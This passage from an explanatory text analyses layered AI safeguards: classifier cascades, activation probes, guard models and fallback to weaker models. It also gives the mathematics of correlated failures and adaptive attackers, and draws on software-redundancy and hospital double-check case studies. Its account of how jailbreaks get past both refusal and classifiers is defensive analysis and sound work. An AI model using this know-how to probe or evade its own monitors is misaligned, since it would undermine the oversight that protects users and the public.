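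In tests by human attackers, this change cut the number of serious vulnerabilities found per attempt by more than half. Some of the improvement may have come from the exchange classifier being a larger model than the output classifier it replaced. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

An exchange classifier could work alongside a separate output classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the simpler arrangement without one. The same weights therefore check both the request and the answer, so a weakness in the classifier can affect both checks.

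### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier required about 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because users don't notice when it flags an exchange. In the first version of the cascade, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

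The chance that a cascade blocks an exchange is

$$P(\text{block}) = P(\text{stage 1 flags}) \times P(\text{stage 2 flags} \mid \text{stage 1 flags})$$

Suppose the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and 98% of attacks, and the second stage flags 1% of the harmless exchanges and 95% of the attacks that reach it. The cascade then blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges and 93.1% of attacks. The second stage removes almost all of the false refusals, but the cascade catches a smaller share of attacks than either stage catches of those that reach it.

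An attack only has to get past either classifier in a two-stage cascade, because the second examines only what the first has flagged. A cascade is therefore not defense in depth, which requires an attack to get past every layer. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets.

OpenAI's monitoring of biology requests also has two tiers, but its first tier sorts by subject, while Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether the content relates to biology and, if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute. A subject filter has the easier task, and it sends even innocent-looking biology questions to the second tier. However, it can miss a biology request that doesn't look like one, and it also sends on a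 great deal of ordinary schoolwork and medicine. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it treats all three models in that family as highly capable in biology and chemistry and has adapted its safeguards to each.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

The first stage of Anthropic's production system is an activation probe. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so reusing them adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

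A linear probe is a weighted sum. At token *t*, it computes

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

where $\psi_t$ is a long list of the model's activations at that token, taken from every layer, and *W* and *b* are learned in training. A positive $z_t$ means that harm is more likely than not. For training, the researchers used about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges prepared for the other classifiers, and used the scores of an existing Constitutional Classifier as labels. They also made two changes to the basic method.

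The first change is smoothing. A single odd token can produce a very high score, which would be enough to stop a harmless answer. Training therefore uses the average of the last *M* scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

With *M* = 16, as in the researchers' experiments, one token scoring 8 among fifteen scoring −4 gives an average of −3.25, which still indicates a harmless text. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give an average of 2. In use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

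The second change concerns the labels, which describe whole exchanges. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes harmful. With an ordinary loss, the paragraph counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so training pushes its score toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how strongly the probe already suspects harm there:

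$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the most suspicious positions. The researchers used $\tau = 1$, so if three positions have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last receives 99.5% of the weight. If an answer becomes harmful later on, the probe can score its opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. But if the probe confidently flags any part of a harmless answer, that part dominates the loss. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe performed best with both changes.

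If the probe's score is high enough, an exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and classifier scores are combined, so neither alone determines the result. For example, a mildly suspicious probe score of 1 and a reassuring classifier score of −2 give −0.35, or about a 41% probability of harm. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. SC Media reports the same two-stage structure for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

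A probe is only partly separate from the model it guards. It has its own weights and threshold, but unlike a text classifier, it relies on the guarded model's internal representation of the conversation instead of forming its own. A jailbreak that changes this representation can therefore affect both the model's refusal and the probe. Each probe also works with only one model, so a new guarded model needs a new probe.

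Anthropic argues that an attacker can fool a model's final answer much more easily than its internal representations. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, which suggests that the probe uses information that text classifiers miss. But this result compares the probe with another classifier, so it doesn't show how often the probe misses attacks that also get past the model's own refusal.

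### Open guard models

Developers who run their own language models can download classifiers, usually called guard models. Llama Guard was fine-tuned on a list of hazard categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a policy that the developer supplies and reasons about it before giving a verdict. The developer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model, but the reasoning takes time.

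Several newer guard models also reason. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares some of them with older ones on three public sets of labeled prompts. The table shows some of the F1 scores, out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

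| Guard model | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights | 49.6 | 47.2 | not given |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 77.3 | 76.8 | not given |
| WildGuard | 81.9 | 88.9 | not given |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion weights | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| LR-Guard trained on ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

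The classifier GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, but it scores about the same on WildGuardMix as WildGuard, which does not. Training data makes a larger difference. The two versions of LR-Guard, the researchers' own model, differ only in their training data, and each beats the other by 14 or 15 points on the test set that matches the data it was trained on. Datasets define harm differently, and a classifier that has learned one definition can do poorly under another.

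LR-Guard is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning in less time. Its teacher model writes out the most innocent reading of a prompt, then the most harmful one, and compares them. LR-Guard learns to represent these steps in 32 special tokens, which it processes all at once. It is about 19 times faster than its teacher when handling one prompt at a time, with similar accuracy. It can reconstruct a written explanation on request, but only after making its decision.

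These scores measure only how well the guards judge requests, not answers or whole exchanges. They also come from fixed test sets, while an attacker can download an open guard model and try any number of inputs against it in private. This is impossible with a classifier that runs only on a provider's servers.

### What the text does not contain

Even a classifier that reads the whole exchange lacks some of the facts it needs. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a network to test its security, which professionals do with the owner's permission. Low-risk dual use mostly helps defenders, and benign use covers everyday work such as debugging.

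Whether a network test is legitimate depends on who is carrying it out and who authorized it. A user can claim to have permission, but the classifier cannot check. For Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block this whole category of requests until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

Whether a classifier should block a search for software flaws also depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that those models cannot find, but to allow many searches that they could also carry out. The correct decision about the same request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

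A classifier that scores one exchange at a time may also miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks. It says it won't use these records to train new Claude models.

### What happens after a flag

What the system does after a flag affects where the provider can set the threshold. If the system blocks the request or stops the answer partway through, every false alarm deprives the user of an answer, so the threshold has to be fairly high. The provider can flag much more if the system passes flagged requests to a good but less capable model, or if a flag only sends the exchange to another check.

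Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that could trigger a switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This arrangement is safe only if the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own.

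Which weaker model receives a flagged request now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also hands some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but it has no such fallback for biology, where Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the most concerning research.

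The classifiers read everything that Fable 5 reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When a flag switches the conversation to a weaker model, it stays there until the user changes it back. The original request may then trigger the classifiers again, because it is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead.

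Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to request fallback to another model. Without it, a blocked request returns a refusal, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. The system reports classifier blocks and the model's own refusals with the same code, but it can add a label that identifies the classifier responsible. If a classifier halts an answer partway through, the fallback model can continue from the text already written. The user keeps everything sent before the halt, including any harmful material.

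At launch, Anthropic handled work that could speed up frontier AI development, such as designing specialized chips, differently from other subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes classifiers for this work. The original version, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's activations. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

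A visible response lets attackers learn which attempts trigger the classifier. Hiding the response denies them that feedback, but honest users may rely on a worse answer without knowing why. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any answer appeared. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it now charges for those blocked by the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, which it says have the lowest rates of false alarms.

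## How much does a second layer add when failures are correlated?

Suppose a model's trained refusal misses 10% of jailbreak attempts and an output classifier misses 5%. If the layers fail independently, 0.5% of attempts (10% × 5%) get past both, producing 5 harmful answers per 1,000 attempts. If the layers tend to miss the same attempts, the rate can be as high as 5%, ten times the product.

### The joint miss rate

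Let *A* equal 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and let *B* do the same for the second layer. Averaged over all attacks, *A* and *B* give the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product *AB* equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, *J*. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

$$J = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(A,B)$$

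A variable that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

$$J = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to stacks of jailbreak defenses. In the example, the square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate by about 2 percentage points to about 2.5%, five times the rate expected under independence.

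The correlation cannot reach 1 here, because the two layers together cannot miss more attacks than the better one misses alone. Whatever the correlation,

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

In the example, the system reaches the upper bound of 5% if the model misses every attack that the classifier misses, and $\rho$ is then about 0.69. At the lower bound of zero, each layer catches everything the other misses, and $\rho$ is about −0.08. The possible range of $\rho$ depends on the two miss rates, so the same correlation can mean different things for different pairs of layers.

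The benefit of a second layer also depends on which layer was there first. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the model. Adding the classifier stops 95 of these if the layers are independent, 75 at $\rho = 0.3$ and 50 at the maximum correlation, so it at least halves the number of harmful answers. If the classifier is there first, 50 attempts get through, and adding trained refusal stops about 45, 25 and none of them in the same three cases. A second layer always helps if its miss rate is lower than the first layer's, but it may add nothing if its miss rate is higher.

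The formula holds only if both miss rates are measured on the same attacks. When the model refuses, the output classifier has no harmful answer to score, so a tester has to get one from another source, such as a model without refusal training.

### How difficulty alone creates correlation

Two layers can fail together even if they have no code or training data in common. The classic argument comes from research on aircraft software, where engineers hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. This is called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose programs would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately, both of their programs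 fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if the layers failed independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Developing the layers separately therefore doesn't make their failures independent, and neither does a low average failure rate.

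The same thing happens with safeguards. Suppose that each of two layers misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 60% of a hard tenth, and that within each group they fail independently. Each layer's overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 6.9\%$$

Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.48%. The true rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.60^2 \approx 3.6\%$$

which is more than seven times as high. The correlation is 0.49, although nothing connects the layers except that the same attacks are hard for both. Nearly all the joint misses come from the hard tenth. If the developer improved both layers so that they missed only 0.1% of ordinary attacks, each would look better in tests, but the joint miss rate would still be 3.6%.

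In software, correlated failures can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a given level of reliability. Eckhardt and Lee took a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000, and calculated how many must vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but seventeen were needed under the distribution of difficulty they considered plausible.

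### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large test of 27 programs written from a single specification by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a reference program.

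Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests, which is about 100 standard deviations fewer. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one extreme case, an Irvine program failed all 323 of the tests that a Virginia program failed, and 936 tests in total. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. The pair's joint failure rate is at its upper bound, but the correlation is only 0.59 because the two programs' individual failure rates differ.

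About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both issues. The programmers gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect from the difficulty argument.

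The result angered some supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that their own experiments had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA studies had never tested whether programs failed independently. Those studies counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which had used a development method close to the one the critics favored. One of the critics took part in that study, which also found that the programs did not fail independently.

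Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures were independent only for the problem they had tested, and they did not say that redundancy was useless. Voting in groups of three lowered the average failure rate of their programs from 0.0007 to 0.00004, though independent failures would have given a rate of about 0.000001. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students and again found many shared failures.

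The experiment is only an indirect model of a guarded system. The 27 programs all did the same job, while a classifier and a model's refusal come from different kinds of training. The test inputs were also random rather than chosen by an attacker.

### Redundancy against an attacker

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the analysis to computer security, where many people doubted that redundancy could help against a deliberate attack. They argued that its value depends on what the attacker has to do. Each extra server adds about the same amount of work if the attacker must guess a separate password for each one, but almost none if all the servers run software with the same flaw.

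They also answered the objection that probability does not apply to deliberate attacks. Probability describes the defender's uncertainty about which attack will come next, even if the attacker knows exactly what he is doing.

Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. Each detector has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A(x)$ or $\theta_B(x)$, which gives its chance of missing attack *x*. If the detectors fail independently on any particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

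$$J = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their overall miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee's formula is the special case in which both functions are the same, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. With different functions it can be. Littlewood and Miller had shown in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that using different development methods can reduce simultaneous failures for this reason.

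To see how much this matters, change the earlier example so that each layer has a different hard tenth. Each still misses 6.9% of attacks overall, but the joint miss rate falls from 3.6% to 0.13%, which is below the independent prediction of 0.48%. Nothing in the layers' separate scores distinguishes the two cases. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. They recommend measuring each detector on each type of attack separately, which also gives a tighter upper bound:

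$$J \le \sum_i P(C_i)\,\min(p_{A|i},\, p_{B|i})$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the share of attacks of type *i*, and $p_{A|i}$ and $p_{B|i}$ are the two layers' miss rates on that type. If the layers have difficulty with different tenths of the attacks, then for each type at least one layer misses only 1%, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed 1%, even if failures within each type are correlated. If both have difficulty with the same tenth, the upper bound remains 6.9%.

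### Two ways to summarize shared failures

Safety engineers often describe shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables every other component in its group. In *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) splits a component's total failure probability *Q* into an independent part and a common part:

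$$Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q$$

Two identical components then fail together with a probability of about $\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 + \beta Q$. For the layers that share a hard tenth, this gives a beta factor of about 0.51. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, reports that a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values from 0.005 to 0.05 for control logic and from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and the equipment they trigger. Those ranges describe industrial hardware, so they can't be used to predict values for language model safeguards. The beta factor also treats components as interchangeable, but two layers with different miss rates are not interchangeable. According to the NRC, nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, but the beta factor can still be useful when data are scarce.

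Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that allows for unequal layers. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

$$n = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}$$

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, or $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ for two layers. It is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, *g* is about 7.1%. At $\rho = 0.3$, *n* is therefore ln(0.0246) / ln(0.0707), or about 1.4.

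| Two layers | Separate miss rates | Correlation | Joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% and 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Moderately correlated | 10% and 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| As correlated as possible | 10% and 5% | 0.69 | 5% | 1.1 |
| Same hard tenth | 6.9% each | 0.49 | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| Different hard tenths | 6.9% each | −0.05 | 0.13% | 2.5 |

The measure's lowest possible value is above 1 when the layers' miss rates differ, so Yang reports that minimum next to each result. The measure also doesn't reflect how strong the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks get a perfect score of 2, even though a quarter of attacks get past both.

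All of these summaries require an estimate of the joint miss rate, and small rates are hard to measure. If a tester sees no joint misses in 600 attacks drawn at random, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.5%. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million attacks. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments on life-critical software cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

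### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

A joint miss rate is an average over some set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker doesn't choose from that set at random. When the same tenth of attacks is hard for both layers to catch, as in the example above, five random attacks have about a 17% chance of getting at least one past both. An attacker who has learned which attacks are hard to catch will send only those. Each then succeeds 36% of the time, so five have about an 89% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent.

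Measuring correlation would not reveal this. The layers fail independently on the hard attacks, so a tester who used only those attacks would measure a correlation of 0 and 2.0 equivalent layers, even though each attack is ten times as likely to succeed as one drawn from the original mix. When an attacker can search for inputs, the important measure is how much work it takes to find one that passes both layers.

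Testing each layer against its own attacker does not show how much a second layer adds, because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, such a test produces a different prompt for each layer. It can show that an attacker can get help with the same harmful task past either layer, but not that any single prompt gets past both. The system may be much stronger than the separate results suggest if each layer catches the prompts that defeat the other. It may be weaker if an attacker who works against both layers at once finds prompts that neither separate search would have produced. When layers run in sequence, earlier layers can also change what later ones receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the success rate against the assembled system as a separate quantity, which testers have to measure by attacking that system.

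### False refusals add up

A harmful answer gets out only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to block a harmless request. If the layers wrongly block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, the system's rate of false refusals is

$$F = f_1 + f_2 - P(\text{both block})$$

The combined false refusal rate of two layers lies between the larger of their individual rates and the sum of both. Suppose the model declines 1% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 0.5%. The combined rate is 1.5% if they never block the same request, and 1% if the model declines everything the classifier would block. Overlap in false refusals lowers the combined rate, so the ideal pair of layers would miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

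Adding up safeguards' separate false-refusal rates can underestimate the rate for the full system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the rates of seven safeguards measured one at a time, they got 60%, but the assembled system refused 83% of harmless requests. The sum cannot account for safeguards that alter the prompt before it reaches the next one.

A developer should therefore compare a second layer with other changes that would add the same number of false refusals, such as making the first layer stricter. In the earlier illustration of classifier thresholds, the classifier missed 20 of 100 dangerous exchanges, and lowering its threshold caught 15 of those 20 but added 800 false refusals. Suppose a second layer would also add 800 false refusals and, by itself, misses 10% of dangerous exchanges. If it fails independently of the first, it catches 18 of the 20 and is the better choice. At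 a correlation of 0.25 it catches only 15, the same as the lower threshold, and at any higher correlation lowering the threshold is better.

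## What has medicine learned from stacking safety checks?

Hospitals also rely on stacked checks. Before a patient receives a drug, a doctor prescribes it, a pharmacist reviews the order, and a nurse reads the label, often with a second nurse checking. Researchers have studied for decades how such checks fail together, many of them using the ideas of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester.

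### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into a teapot. As Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of his work, he was making tea when his cat began howling for food. He noticed that the mistake came from doing two similar tasks at once and so wasn't random. He later argued that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. If so, a second person checking the work under the same conditions may well miss the same thing as the first.

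After Chernobyl, the Challenger accident and other disasters of the 1980s, Reason turned from studying individual slips to studying whole organizations. In *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, he distinguished active errors from latent ones. Active errors are made by front-line workers, such as pilots and control-room crews, and have almost immediate effects. Latent errors usually come from designers, managers and maintenance staff, and can lie dormant for years until they combine with other factors. Reason later replaced "latent error" with "latent condition" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being a mistake.

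Reason's early evidence came from nuclear power. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cited an industry analysis of 180 significant events that identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes. Design faults accounted for 33%, and many of the others began in maintenance or management. The proportions depend partly on how far back investigators look, since deeper investigations tend to find more latent conditions.

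Wreathall also contributed the idea of defense in depth, which was already standard in nuclear engineering. In 1987, he drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

The best-known version of the Swiss cheese model appeared in *Human error* (2000), a short article that Reason wrote for the *British Medical Journal*. In it, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

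Active failures make holes that usually don't last long. Latent conditions can create lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, and can also make active failures more likely, for example by leaving a ward short of staff. Reason thought organizations should concentrate on latent conditions, because they can find and fix these before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to predict.

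In the article, Reason says little about why holes in different slices would line up. Two years earlier, in *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) had argued that an organization's culture affects all of its defenses, so a bad culture can open gaps in several of them and keep those gaps aligned.

### How the idea reached hospitals

Reason's distinction entered mainstream medicine through the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a US report first released in 1999. The report became famous for estimating that medical errors in hospitals killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year. Its chapter on causes relies heavily on Reason and on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems.

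The chapter describes a case from heart surgery. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three pumps to deliver different drugs. One pump was a slightly different model from those she had used before. The anesthesiologist normally checked the pumps, but an earlier operation had run late, so he only glanced at them. During surgery, one pump let its drug flow freely, and the patient received an overdose but recovered.

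The anesthesiologist blamed the way the nurse had set up the equipment, while the nurse blamed the anesthesiologist's check of it. The Institute of Medicine treats the free flow of the drug as the active error and lists latent errors including the crowded schedule, the lack of a standard checklist and the nurse's limited training on the equipment. Hospitals typically respond to such a case by retraining the nurse, which leaves the other latent errors in place.

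### The vincristine case at Nottingham

On January 4, 2001, a doctor at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, England, injected the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the spine of an 18-year-old man who had largely recovered from leukemia. Vincristine should go into a vein, and injecting it into the spine is almost always fatal. Staff quickly discovered the error and tried to reverse it, but the patient died just over three weeks later.

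Doctors already knew about this danger. According to *Not again* (2001), a comment in the *British Medical Journal*, newspapers counted up to 13 identical cases in the previous 15 years. Less than a year before the Nottingham case, England's chief medical officer had said the health service should eliminate this error.

In a government-commissioned investigation, *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, Toft (2001) attributed the death to a failure of the whole system, both technical and social, and made 48 recommendations. The patient was supposed to receive a spinal injection of another drug that day and vincristine into a vein the next day. The hospital had several safeguards to keep the two drugs apart, but each had a weakness before the patient arrived.

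| Safeguard | Latent condition | Active failure |
|---|---|---|
| The two drugs go to the patient on different days | Nurses had begun bringing both drugs to the ward on the same day, to save patients trouble | The doctors gave both drugs in one session |
| The pharmacy packs them separately | Ward staff routinely asked for both together, and pharmacists agreed | The pharmacy released both syringes in one clear bag, although its own log said to send them separately |
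| Written rules on the ward | Two versions were in use, and one lacked the rule against giving both drugs on the same day | The doctors did not check the treatment plan carefully |
| Warnings on the syringe | The label gave the route in smaller type than the drug's name, and partly covered a printed warning | The supervising doctor read out the name, drug and dose, but not the route |
| A more senior doctor supervises | The hospital had given new doctors little training in these dangers | The supervisor, three days into his post, took on a task outside his duties |
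| The equipment itself | Both syringes fitted the spinal needle | None was needed |

These safeguards gave less protection than their number suggests. Separate days and separate packages were meant to be two barriers, but staff weakened both for the same reason, to make treatment easier for patients. This patient often missed appointments and was unlikely to come on two days in a row. The supervising doctor also agreed to help because nobody else seemed to be available. Reason calls this a "lethal convergence of benevolence" in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*.

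The staff also relied too much on each other. A nurse trained in chemotherapy fetched the bag and checked the patient's name on both syringes, but left it to the doctors to check the drugs and their routes. The junior doctor who gave the injection had never learned how dangerous vincristine was in the spine. His supervisor assumed the junior doctor knew the patient and the treatment. When the junior doctor took the second syringe, he asked whether the vincristine was meant for the spine, but the supervisor did not realize what the question meant.

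Reason thinks the supervisor could reasonably have assumed that so many safeguards would not all fail. If both syringes in the bag were for the spine, there was no need to read out the route. The other safeguards had weakened his own check, because he trusted them to have caught any mistake.

A single fatal case cannot show how often these safeguards had worked. The Institute of Medicine also warns of hindsight bias, in which warning signs look more obvious to an investigator who knows the outcome than they did to the people involved.

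Many of the inquiry's recommendations would improve existing safeguards through better training, clearer labels and separate prescription charts. The *External Inquiry* also called for a new spinal needle with a different connector, so that a syringe meant for a vein would not fit. Unlike another signature or warning, this barrier doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or attention. The Australian guidance *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine* also recommends a physical change, which is for pharmacists to prepare the drug in a small intravenous bag instead of a syringe. This makes it much harder to mistake for a spinal injection. In *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, Noble and Donaldson describe the problem as a classic systems error that had gone unsolved for nearly 40 years.

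### Does a second check help?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the correct drug, dose and route from the prescription without knowing what the first nurse concluded, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and ask whether it contains five milliliters, so that the second nurse only has to agree.

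There is little good evidence that double-checking prevents medication errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies from hospitals and simulations and rated only three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

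Westbrook and colleagues (2021) made that distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some form of double-check for 93.5% of these, but 92.5% of the doses got a primed check and only 36 (1%) got an independent one. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

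For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it. However, the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

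The study shows that a hospital can require a second check, see excellent compliance and still get almost no independent checks. It included only 36 examples of independent checks, far too few to tell whether they fail. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses.

Giving the second checker separate information may not be enough either. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, give the example of two physicists who check the same radiation treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, they may both be rushed and miss the same critical item. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes both checks fail. They could also miss the same item for different reasons, for instance if one was rushed and the other misread a confusing display. Reducing the workload would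 then fix only one of the two failures.

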